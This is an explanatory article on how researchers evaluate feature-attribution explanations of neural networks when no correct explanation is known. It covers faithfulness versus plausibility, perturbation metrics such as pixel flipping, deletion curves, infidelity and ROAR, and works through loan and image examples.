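# Evaluating explanations of AI models when no correct explanation is known

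## Why there is no correct explanation to compare with

Researchers in explainable AI try to show why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Much of their work concerns neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights set during training. Anyone who has the weights can rerun the calculation behind an output, but it involves far too many multiplications and additions for a person to see what mattered. Explanation methods condense the calculation, often into a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for its importance to one output. An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model relied on.

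Nobody normally has a correct, or ground-truth, explanation of a neural network to compare an attribution with, so researchers have tried many other ways to test attributions. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups.

### One image and one loan

Suppose a network labels a photograph "bird". An attribution gives every pixel a number, and software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap over the photograph, brightest where the pixels mattered most to the label.

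Suppose a model turns down a loan application. In the United States, the lender must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the official interpretation of the rules requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can compute an attribution over the entries in the application (length of credit history, late payments and so on) and give the entries with the largest values as the reasons. If the attribution is unfaithful, the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. A lender could also give an innocuous reason for a decision based on a protected characteristic such as race.

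Evaluation studies tend to test the same few attribution methods:

- Gradient: how fast the output changes when one feature changes very slightly.
- Gradient times input: the gradient multiplied by the feature's value.
- Integrated Gradients: gradients averaged along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, then multiplied by the difference between the two.
- GradCAM: a coarse heatmap built from the last convolutional layer of an image network, with each of the layer's pattern detectors weighted by its gradient.
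- Guided Backpropagation: a gradient calculation that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.
- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation): the output score, shared out backwards from layer to layer by fixed rules until it reaches the input.
- LIME: the coefficients of a simple linear model fitted to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input.
- Random map: random numbers that ignore the model, used as a control.

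These methods often disagree. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used four methods to explain why a network predicted diabetes for one person. Integrated Gradients gave body mass index a positive importance, meaning it pushed the prediction towards diabetes. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over the different orders in which features could be added, gave it a negative importance. Anyone who wants to use one of these results needs a reason to prefer it to the other.

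### Faithful and plausible

An explanation that looks better to people is not necessarily a more accurate account of the model. When people prefer a heatmap concentrated on the bird to one that highlights the branches behind it, they are judging plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in 2020, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates their point that an explanation can have either property without the other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a faithful attribution describes what the model does, regardless of what a human would have done with the same input.

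If most bird photographs in the training data had branches in them, the network may well have learned to look for branches. A heatmap that highlights the branches would then be accurate, even though it looks odd. In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) make this point about maps that highlight the background. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a model that diagnosed disease from X-rays partly by using laterality markers, the letters on the film that show left and right. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. The explanation faithfully showed that the model relied on the markers, but it showed this in exactly the same form as the model's reliance on cloudy areas of the lung. To see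 that the markers were spurious, a reader had to know where the images came from and what radiologists examine.

Judging a heatmap by its looks therefore confuses whether the model is sound with whether the explanation is faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the four possible combinations. A map centred on the bird can come from a sound model faithfully explained, or from a flawed model whose flaw is hidden by an unfaithful explanation. A map centred on the branches can come from a flawed model faithfully explained, or from a sound model badly explained. The viewer sees only the map, and according to Dembinsky and colleagues, judging it by its looks leads to the correct conclusion in only one of the four cases.

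### Checking an explanation needs the missing knowledge

To judge an explanation by more than how it looks, an evaluator would have to know what the network relied on, which is what the explanation was meant to show. Arias-Duart and colleagues note that a person who understood the network well enough to check an explanation would not need one. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this a contradiction because if researchers could extract the true importance of each feature from a black box, it would not be a black box.

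The argument is sound, but it leaves room to show that some attributions are wrong without the full knowledge of the model needed to confirm one completely. For example, if a loan model multiplies one column by zero, an attribution that ranks that column first is wrong, and a reviewer can see this without understanding the rest of the model.

Another difficulty would remain even with full knowledge. Shanklin and colleagues give an example of a loan model in which everything relevant is known. Four facts about an applicant raise the model's risk score. A short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons for a denial. This averaging rule, on which SHAP is based, splits a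 joint effect between the factors that cause it.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries under the first measure, and credit history and credit use under the second. Both columns are accurate. The Shapley shares add up to the 9.5 points that the four facts contribute together, while the last column adds up to 13.5 because it counts the joint effect twice. Yet the last column is more useful to an applicant whose credit use the lender recorded wrongly. However, if a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, correcting only one when both are bad changes nothing, so the measure attributes none of the penalty to either.

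Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified, because an attribution is a list of numbers and someone has to decide what they mean before anyone can call the attribution true or false. Once that is decided, the question can have a definite answer. So we lack a correct explanation both because the network is too complicated to read and because "importance" has several reasonable meanings, which give different answers even for a model simple enough to work through by hand.

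In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) apply the circularity to evaluation methods and call the problem the Challenge of Unverifiability. They describe a chain of three functions. A model turns an input into a prediction, an explanation method turns the model, input and prediction into an attribution, and an evaluation method turns the attribution into a score. Researchers can check predictions against the labels in test data, but they have no such labels for attributions. Since the score is computed from an attribution they can't verify, they can't verify the score either.

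On this view, nobody can establish whether an evaluation method measures what it claims to measure (its validity). Researchers can still study whether it gives consistent results (its reliability), and Hedström and colleagues built a tool called MetaQuantus to do this. They illustrate the practical problem by explaining a digit-recognising network with three methods and applying two established scores for faithfulness. The gradient method came first on one score and last on the other.

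Suppose someone blanks out the hundred pixels that are brightest in the bird's heatmap, and the network's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The fall is a fact about the network that anyone can check by repeating the measurement. But we can't verify whether it shows that the heatmap is faithful, because that inference depends on an assumption about how a network should react when it loses the pixels it relied on.

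### Three substitutes for the missing answer

Some researchers avoid the problem by using a substitute for the correct explanation. They have mainly tried regions marked by people, data with planted features and the coefficients of simple models.

In tests with marked regions, an annotator outlines the bird and the evaluator checks how much of the heatmap falls inside the outline. In one version from 2018, the pointing game, a method succeeds if its single most important pixel lies on the object. However, the outline stays the same regardless of which parts of the image the network uses. If one network recognises birds by their shape and another by the branches, a faithful method passes for the first but fails for the second, because it highlights the branches. An unfaithful method that always highlights the central object passes for both. Rawal and colleagues object that such tests violate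 model relativism, the principle that an explanation's grade should depend on which model it explains. Akhavan Rahnama calls the same weakness a "blame problem" because the evaluator cannot tell whether a poor result is due to the explanation or the model.

Planted features give the evaluator more control. Real data rarely come with known locations for the features that matter, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes, so researchers write their own rule for producing the labels. In a data set called Orange Skin, each example has ten random numbers and the label depends on the squares of the first four. The planted answer is that those four matter and the other six do not. But training rewards a network only for getting labels right, so it may learn a different rule. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*,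 made this objection to tests that paste an irrelevant object into an image and expect it to receive zero importance, because such tests assume that the network cannot have learned to use the object. Akhavan Rahnama shows such a mismatch in a network trained on artificial clusters of points. For one cluster, the planted answer gave no importance to the horizontal feature, although the network's nearest decision boundary separated the points by that feature.

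Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, try to repair this by taking the answer from the trained model instead of from the rule behind the data. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds with six parts, such as beak, wings and tail. They remove one part at a time and define its true importance as the resulting change in output:

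importance of a part = output for the whole bird − output for the bird without that part

The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images are not strange to the network. The researchers tested nine explanation methods on bird silhouettes, time series derived from the silhouettes, and a table of numbers. None matched the defined answer consistently. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best average for silhouettes was 0.38, while the gradient method reached 0.98 on the table.

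That last figure is somewhat suspect because of how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define importance for the table. They define a column's importance as the change in output when its value drops by one step out of a hundred. A gradient measures almost exactly the effect of such a small change, so the high score follows largely from the definition. The framework also removes one part at a time, which credits each of two interacting parts with their whole joint effect, a choice also made in the loan example. The framework solves the problem of a network that ignores the planted rule, but it does so by treating one meaning of importance as the truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add that synthetic data may not capture the complexity of real cases.

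The last substitute is to use simple models whose workings are known. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Akhavan Rahnama considers this the most reasonable option because the correct explanation comes from the model being explained, so any error must come from the explanation method. But a linear model can provide more than one answer. Suppose a model's score is 0.7 times the first feature plus 0.3 times the second, and an applicant's values are 1 and 5. The first feature has the larger coefficient, but the second contributes more to this applicant's score, 1.5 against 0.7. Researchers have proposed both coefficients and contributions as ground truth. The gradient method reproduces the coefficients exactly, and gradient times input reproduces the contributions exactly, so the choice of ground truth determines which method scores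 better.

The usual ways of measuring agreement lose more information. Evaluators often check only whether an explanation ranks the features in the same order as the coefficients, or gives them the same signs. Rawal and colleagues give the example of two models, each with two features. One model has weights of 0.99 and 0.01, so the second feature hardly matters. The other has weights of 0.99 and 0.98, so the features matter almost equally. Any explanation that gives both features positive importance and ranks the first higher gets a perfect score for both models. Rawal and colleagues call this absurd, which seems right for scores based on order and sign.

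However, part of the problem comes from those scores, and a different measure of agreement would fix that part. If each model's weights are rescaled to add up to one, the Euclidean distance between them and an explanation of (0.6, 0.4) is about 0.55 for the first model and 0.14 for the second. The larger problem would remain, because researchers designed these methods for models they could not read. Success on a linear model is weak evidence about a deep network, where the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

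### The four parts of an evaluation without ground truth

Most evaluations of neural networks therefore do without a correct answer and look at how something responds to a disturbance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions, which is one reason their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Taking such an evaluation apart makes its assumptions easier to find. It has four parts: the noise, which is a deliberate disturbance of the input, the weights or the training labels; the assumed response, which is the evaluator's premise about how the model or a faithful explanation should react; the comparison between what was expected and what happened; and the form of the result. Two common designs look like this:

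| Part | Deleting pixels from the bird photograph | Scrambling the network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Cover the highest-ranked pixels in grey | Replace trained weights with random ones |
| Assumed response | The score for "bird" falls sharply if the heatmap is faithful | A faithful heatmap changes |
| Comparison | The network's score before and after | The heatmap before and after |
| Form of the result | A number: the size of the fall | A verdict: pass if the heatmaps differ |

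The second row matters most. A score for "bird" might fall because the grey pixels covered the evidence, or because the network was never trained on photographs with grey holes and its output for them is arbitrary. Arias-Duart and colleagues raised this concern about altered images in general, and based their own measure, the Focus score, on collages of unaltered photographs.

Shanklin and colleagues arrived at a similar breakdown in 2026. They rewrite eight published faithfulness scores in terms of which altered inputs the evaluator compares, what counts as a favourable response, and how the evaluator combines the responses into one number. Their scheme covers only evaluations that don't change the model, so it leaves out the right-hand column of the table.

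The distinction in the table's last row comes from Arias-Duart and colleagues, who in 2021 divided noise-based evaluations into categorical and numeric ones. A categorical test returns pass or fail. Their examples include the weight-scrambling test and the axiom of completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for a baseline. A numeric score returns a quantity, as in pixel flipping, a 2015 procedure that alters the most relevant pixels and records the effect on the prediction. They made this division because a categorical test can show whether a method has some property but helps little in choosing among several methods that all have it, whereas numeric scores can be ranked. They wanted to compare six explanation methods, so they proposed a numeric score. However, a ranking doesn't show whether the top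 method is good enough to use. Akhavan Rahnama points out that scores based on removing features have no accepted threshold for how large a change in the output should count as a success.

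## Noise in the input: removing or replacing features

Like deleting pixels from the bird photograph, most numeric scores for faithfulness are based on the premise that removing the features a model relied on most should change its output most.

A network that takes photographs as input needs a value for every pixel, so an evaluator who removes a feature has to replace it with another value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the common replacements: zero, the average across the data, the value from a random training example, or something suited to the kind of data, such as a blurred copy of the image. The choice of replacement can determine which explanation scores better.

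### Pixel flipping

Pixel flipping began with handwritten digits whose pixels were either on or off. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, identified which pixels in a 3 counted most against reading it as an 8 and flipped those first. After enough flips, the network read the 3 as an 8. Turning a 4 into a 9 worked less well. The altered image was a noisy blob on top of a stick, and although the score for 4 fell sharply, the score for 9 rose only moderately.

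Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to colour photographs:

1. Divide the photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by their importance in the heatmap.
2. Replace every pixel in the top square with a random value, and record the network's score for the label it originally gave.
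3. Leave that square damaged and do the same to the next one, until 100 squares (about 16% of the image) have gone.
4. Repeat the process ten times to even out the effect of the random values, and average over 5,040 images.

They summarise the results as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = average over images of [1 / (L + 1)] × Σ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), summed from k = 0 to L

Here x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k replacements, f is the network's score and L is the number of replacements. A larger area is better. Suppose the score for "bird" starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 as three squares are replaced. The drops from the starting score are 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, so the area is 0.35. Another heatmap ranks the same three squares in a different order, giving scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and an area of 0.25. Both sequences end with the same damaged image,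 but the heatmap with the larger area ranked the most influential squares earlier.

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with the size of the gradient, a random order, and deconvolution, which sends the output backwards through the network and discards negative signals. LRP had the largest area on all three image collections, and deconvolution came second. One of the team, Sebastian Bach, had also led the work on LRP. The team argues that the test does not favour LRP, because the test's premise does not depend on how LRP divides up the score.

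They also chose random replacement values because they consider a region highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They think a more specialised replacement would make the test too narrow.

### Average Drop

An evaluator can also keep what the explanation highlights and remove the rest. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) does this by multiplying each pixel by its value in the heatmap, so that bright areas survive and dark areas fade to black. Average Drop is the percentage of confidence that the network loses as a result:

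Average Drop = average over images of 100 × max(0, Y − O) / Y

Y is the network's confidence on the full image, and O is its confidence on the highlighted part alone. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50%, and a rise counts as zero. Lower scores are better, since a good heatmap should preserve the parts of the image the network uses.

*Grad-CAM++* reports that its new method, also called Grad-CAM++, had a lower Average Drop than GradCAM on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet (36.84% against 46.56%) and PASCAL VOC (19.53% against 28.54%). But GradCAM did better on a second measure computed from the same masked PASCAL VOC images, which was how often confidence rose when the network received only the highlighted part (21.43% of images against 18.96%).

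Average Drop has a more basic flaw in that a heatmap can score well by highlighting almost everything. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed this with a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM. Its map has the value 1 nearly everywhere and 0 in the top-left corner, whatever the image or the network. On the image network VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for the best of five real methods.

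Poppi and colleagues' remedy combines Average Drop with two other measures, one of which penalises maps that highlight much of the image. Fake-CAM scores almost zero on the combined metric. But the penalty favours small maps for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. If a network uses the whole scene to recognise a forest, a faithful map has to be large.

### Deletion and insertion curves

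*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores, deletion and insertion, that track the network's confidence as pixels are removed or restored. For deletion, the evaluator sets pixels to zero a few at a time, starting with the most important according to the explanation, until none remain, and plots the network's confidence after each step. A faithful explanation should produce an early, steep fall, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, the evaluator starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order until the image is complete. Confidence should rise early, so a larger area is better.

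The RISE paper used these scores to test its explanation method, also called RISE. The method covers random parts of an image thousands of times and gives high importance to pixels that were visible when the model's confidence was high. On the ResNet50 network, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and GradCAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. RISE had the best score on both, but a method that works by covering pixels may have an advantage in a test that also covers pixels.

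Deletion scores easily distinguish Fake-CAM from real methods, because its map has almost equal values everywhere and so gives no useful order for removing pixels. In Poppi and colleagues' results for VGG-16, Fake-CAM's deletion score was 32.87 (on a scale of 0 to 100), worse than the real methods' scores of 8.82 to 11.59. Insertion was less reliable. On the same network, Fake-CAM scored 35.70, better than three of the five real methods, including GradCAM at 19.56, though every real method scored better than Fake-CAM on the other five networks they tested.

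Petsiuk and colleagues used black pixels for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. They used blurring for insertion because restoring an oval region on a plain background can make the network detect a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem because the restored region has no sharp edges against its surroundings, and it raised the insertion scores of every method. They found that blurring small regions did not help with deletion, since a good network can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. They describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. That is a questionable reason for choosing a replacement value, since a value might lower confidence quickly by confusing the network.

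*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and tests the network on inputs close to it, while insertion starts from a black image, far from the real one. It adds that insertion favours spread-out maps, which restore useful secondary details sooner. The argument about closeness is strongest for the early part of the deletion curve, since by the end the image is as black as the one insertion starts from.

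### Comparing predicted and observed changes

The scores so far mostly use the order of the features. An attribution also contains numbers, and an evaluator can treat them as predictions of how much the output will change.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation. The evaluator picks many random sets of features, all of the same size, and replaces each set in turn:

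faithfulness correlation = corr over sets S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The score is 1 if the summed attributions rise exactly in line with the observed falls in the output, and −1 if they run in exactly the opposite direction. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate because nobody can try every set when there are many features.

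A correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution leaves it unchanged. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measures the size of the error instead:

infidelity = average over disturbances I of [ I · φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

The vector I lists the amount subtracted from each feature. Multiplying each amount by the feature's attribution and adding up the results gives I · φ, the predicted fall in the output. The rest of the formula subtracts the observed fall and squares the difference, so a lower score is better.

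Yeh and colleagues left the choice of disturbance open, and proved that different disturbances make different explanations optimal:

| Disturbance | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | The gradient |
| One feature at a time set to zero | The effect of removing each feature alone, once multiplied by the feature's value |
| Random sets of features set to zero, with particular weights for sets of different sizes | Shapley values, once multiplied by the feature's value |

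They present this as a strength, because it brings many methods into one framework and suggests new ones. But it is a problem for someone who wants to know which existing method is most faithful, because the choice of disturbance largely determines which method scores best. Shanklin and colleagues also proved that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from scores that only remove or keep the top features.

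### A known model with two winners

A model small enough to check by hand shows how much depends on the replacement value. Let the output be f = 2a + b, with inputs a = 1 and b = 3, so that f = 5. The gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b, so it ranks a first. Gradient times input is 2 for a and 3 for b, so it ranks b first. Suppose the averages in the training data are 0 for a and 2.5 for b.

| Feature | Gradient | Gradient times input | Fall when replaced by zero | Fall when replaced by its average |
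|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

With zero as the replacement value, removing b lowers the output more, so gradient times input wins. With averages, removing a lowers the output more, so the gradient wins. The other scores give the same reversal:

- **Pixel flipping.** With zeros, the AOPC is 2.67 for gradient times input and 2.33 for the gradient. With averages, it is 1.0 for gradient times input and 1.5 for the gradient.
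- **Faithfulness correlation, one feature at a time.** With zeros, gradient times input scores 1 and the gradient scores −1. With averages, the two scores swap. (Two data points always give a perfect correlation in one direction or the other, so only the sign matters here.)

Infidelity multiplies each feature's attribution by the amount subtracted from that feature. For a linear model, the gradient multiplied by this amount is exactly the change in the output, so the gradient has an infidelity of zero for both replacement values. Gradient times input scores badly because it already includes a multiplication by the input. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing attributions that describe the model's sensitivity separately from those that describe the total change in output, because the two capture different things. For the second kind, the predicted fall in output is the sum of the removed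 features' attributions. If an evaluator scores both explanations this way, against this advice, the better-scoring explanation again depends on the replacement value. With zeros, the average squared error is 0 for gradient times input and 2 for the gradient. With averages, it is 3.125 for gradient times input and 0.125 for the gradient.

As with the loan notice, we can know the model completely and still not know which explanation is better. Replacing b by zero measures how much b contributes compared with having none of it. Replacing b by its average measures how much this input differs from a typical one, and here the difference is small because 3 is close to 2.5. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a loan applicant who asks why they did worse than most people probably wants the comparison with the average.

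One option is to replace features with the reference value that the explanation uses. Gradient times input implicitly compares the input with zero, so its test should set removed features to zero. This makes each test fairer but makes explanations harder to compare. If two explanations use different reference values, no single replacement value is fair to both, and their ranking depends partly on which value the evaluator picked.

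The same thing happens with real networks. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, scored three explanation methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using two common replacements. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Random noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Size of the gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP (an approximation of SHAP) | 23.94 | 24.87 |

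LRP moved from last place to first. Wickstrøm and colleagues studied how someone could deliberately exploit such choices, but an evaluator following ordinary practice could also get either table.

Black pixels are a particularly poor replacement for these digits because, as Wickstrøm and colleagues point out, setting a pixel to zero on a black background may change nothing. Yet empty areas can be evidence for a digit. Samek and colleagues give the example of a 3, which differs from an 8 partly in the strokes missing on its left side. An explanation that highlights those empty areas could be entirely faithful, but painting them black would leave the image unchanged, so the explanation would get no credit for highlighting them.

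### When damage to the input lowers the score

Even with an agreed replacement value, the output may fall because the input is unlike anything in the training data, as with the grey holes in the bird photograph. Researchers call such inputs off-distribution or out-of-distribution.

Suppose a table of loan applications records income twice, in columns a and b, and the two columns agree for every applicant in the training data. One model computes its score as a, and another as 5b − 4a. Both give the same score whenever the columns agree, so we can't tell them apart using real applications. For an applicant with 2 in both columns, both models return 2. If b is then replaced with zero, the first model still returns 2, but the second returns −8.

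The fall is real in the sense that the formula 5b − 4a does depend on b. But the fall of 10 is five times the original score, and it comes from a combination of values absent from the training data, so it tells an applicant very little about why the model gave them a 2. Large networks have far more freedom in how they score such combinations than a formula with two columns, because many different settings of the weights fit the same training data.

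Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) made a similar argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that if removing words gives a text classifier an input unlike its training data, its output partly reflects accidents such as its random initial weights. They compared five ways of removing words and found that some produced inputs less like the training data than others. An evaluator can therefore reduce the problem by choosing a better removal method, even without knowing the correct explanation.

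Samek and colleagues had already seen a related effect in photographs. They tested a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, on new photographs from that collection and on photographs from another, SUN397. On MIT Places, removing squares in the order given by the gradient was at first clearly better than removing them at random, but on SUN397 it was worse. They attribute this to the SUN397 photographs lying outside the network's training data, where its gradients are less meaningful. The two collections may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, the SUN397 photographs were ordinary and undamaged, and squares of random noise probably take an image much further from the training data.

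The size of the removed pieces also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently can cause adversarial effects, in which slight changes to the pixels produce large swings in the model's confidence. Yeh and colleagues removed whole squares because they were concerned that removing scattered pixels loses almost no information while the neighbouring pixels remain. Larger pieces solve both problems but leave conspicuous shapes in the image, and these shapes produce the false balloon.

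The usual safeguard is to compare each explanation with removing the same number of squares in a random order. Random removal also damages the image, so if removing squares in the explanation's order causes a much larger fall, damage alone probably doesn't explain the difference. This control is useful, but it assumes that damage is equally confusing to the network wherever it occurs. A heatmap often highlights one compact region, and covering it leaves a single large patch with a recognisable outline, while random removal leaves scattered specks. The network may respond differently to the patch and the specks even if neither covers anything it relied on.

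Later work has not solved this problem. Wickstrøm and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it can be very hard to make sure a curve reflects the quality of the explanation rather than the network's response to strange inputs. Researchers have tried retraining the network on altered inputs, using more realistic replacements, and building mosaics from unaltered photographs.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, applied these scores to 32 tables of data from different fields. They tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation, which replaces each feature by its average and takes the change in output as the feature's importance. One of their scores, Faithfulness Estimate, compares the attributions with the changes in the prediction when features are disturbed. Another, Selectivity,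 is pixel flipping applied to columns. The figures below are averages for models with moderate accuracy (F1 scores of 70 to 75%), on cases that all the models classified correctly:

| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Ablation | 0.905 | 0.488 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.495 |

Feature Ablation scores far better than the other two methods on Faithfulness Estimate, but all three score about the same on Selectivity. Pereira and colleagues suspect that Feature Ablation does well on Faithfulness Estimate because the method and the score rely on similar disturbances. This seems likely, since Feature Ablation measures the effect of replacing a feature and Faithfulness Estimate tests how well a method predicts that effect.

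They consider Selectivity a fairer way to compare Feature Ablation with the others. However, Selectivity also replaces features one by one, so it isn't neutral either. Every order of removal starts with the same input and ends with the same fully replaced one, so much of the area under the curve is the same for every explanation, particularly when a table has few columns. This may partly explain why Selectivity scores differ so little between explanations.

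*Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) applied five explanation methods to three models that predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that helps switch genes on and off, will attach to a stretch of DNA. The tests covered five transcription factors. The deletion test replaced the most important letters of the DNA sequence with N, a neutral symbol. The insertion test started with a fully masked sequence and restored the letters in order of importance.

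For the factor CTCF, which has a long and distinctive binding pattern, the methods differed clearly on one of the models, Nucleotide Transformer v3. The prediction fell fastest when letters were deleted in the order ranked by in silico mutagenesis, a method that makes mutations on a computer and records their effect on the model. Most of the difference between methods appeared within the first 20 to 50 letters deleted. For two other factors, SP1 and TBP, the deletion scores of all five methods clustered near 1.0 on the same model, meaning that the predicted probability stayed high as letters were deleted. The methods' explanations still differed, as no two methods had a rank correlation above 0.373 when averaged over all the models and factors.

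Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably found what drove the predictions for SP1 and TBP. The insertion results support this conclusion for SP1. The prediction persisted after the top-ranked letters were removed, and restoring those letters did little to recover it, much less than for the other factors.

But the models may not have relied on a short list of letters. Zhou and colleagues chose SP1, which attaches to regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP, which attaches to regions rich in A and T, to test whether a model had merely learned these overall proportions. If it had, the evidence would be spread along the whole sequence, and removing a few dozen letters would make little difference however well an explanation ranked them. The model might also give high probabilities to sequences full of the masking symbol, N, for no good reason. A deletion score near 1.0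 could therefore come from a poor explanation or from either of these causes.

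## Evaluations that keep the input close to real data

Retraining the DNA models on sequences that contain the symbol N would remove one of these causes. N would then be part of the training data, so a high probability for a masked sequence would be more likely to reflect the remaining letters. But retraining, like the other remedies for off-distribution inputs, adds its own assumption.

### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

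Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because damaged images are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but 0.5% of damaged ones. New networks trained on damaged photographs classified 63.53% of damaged ones correctly. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed to recognise the images, and most of the original network's fall to 0.5% came from its unfamiliarity with the damage.

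Their evaluation, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Explain the original network's output for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of each image's pixels with the average colour, and make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered training set, and measure their accuracy on the matching test set.
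4. Compare the result with removing pixels at random. A larger fall in accuracy counts as a better explanation.

On three image collections, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random removal and no better than a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in an image without using the network. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over 15 noisy copies of the input, did no better than random removal. Two of its variants did far better. One squares the values before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

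ROAR does not measure what the original network relied on, because the networks in step 3 are not the network that produced the explanations. These results are therefore not strong evidence against the gradient methods. Suppose the loan table with two identical income columns, a and b, also has a column c for age. The original model relies heavily on a, slightly on c and not at all on b.

| Explanation | Order of removal | After one column is gone | After two columns are gone |
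|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | a, c, b | No fall, because the new model uses b | Small fall, because age is gone |
| Unfaithful | a, b, c | No fall, because the new model uses b | Large fall, because income is gone |

ROAR gives a better score to the unfaithful explanation, which gives second place to a column the model ignored. The spare copy of income also hides the importance of a in the first step. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features are a problem and suggest measuring accuracy at many levels of removal, since a sudden drop would show when the last copy was removed. That would reveal the redundancy, but it wouldn't change which explanation scores better.

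They also acknowledge that retraining produces a different model, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model. In the loan example, column b is informative about the label, but the original model never used it. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of a data set's key features than a measurement of one particular model, which seems right.

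Hooker and colleagues supported retraining with an experiment that shows the same difference. They generated data with 16 columns, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the columns in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the twelve uninformative columns, but with retraining it didn't fall until they reached the informative ones. They concluded that the test without retraining had made a bad ranking look good.

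However, their formula adds a shared source of noise to all 16 columns. A model can use a column that contains only noise to cancel the noise in another column, just as you can subtract the weight of a box to find the weight of its contents. The least-squares model they used does this by giving weight to the twelve "uninformative" columns. Removing those columns lowers its accuracy partly because it relied on them. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using the remaining four. ROAR therefore correctly showed that a model can do without the twelve columns, even though the original model used them.

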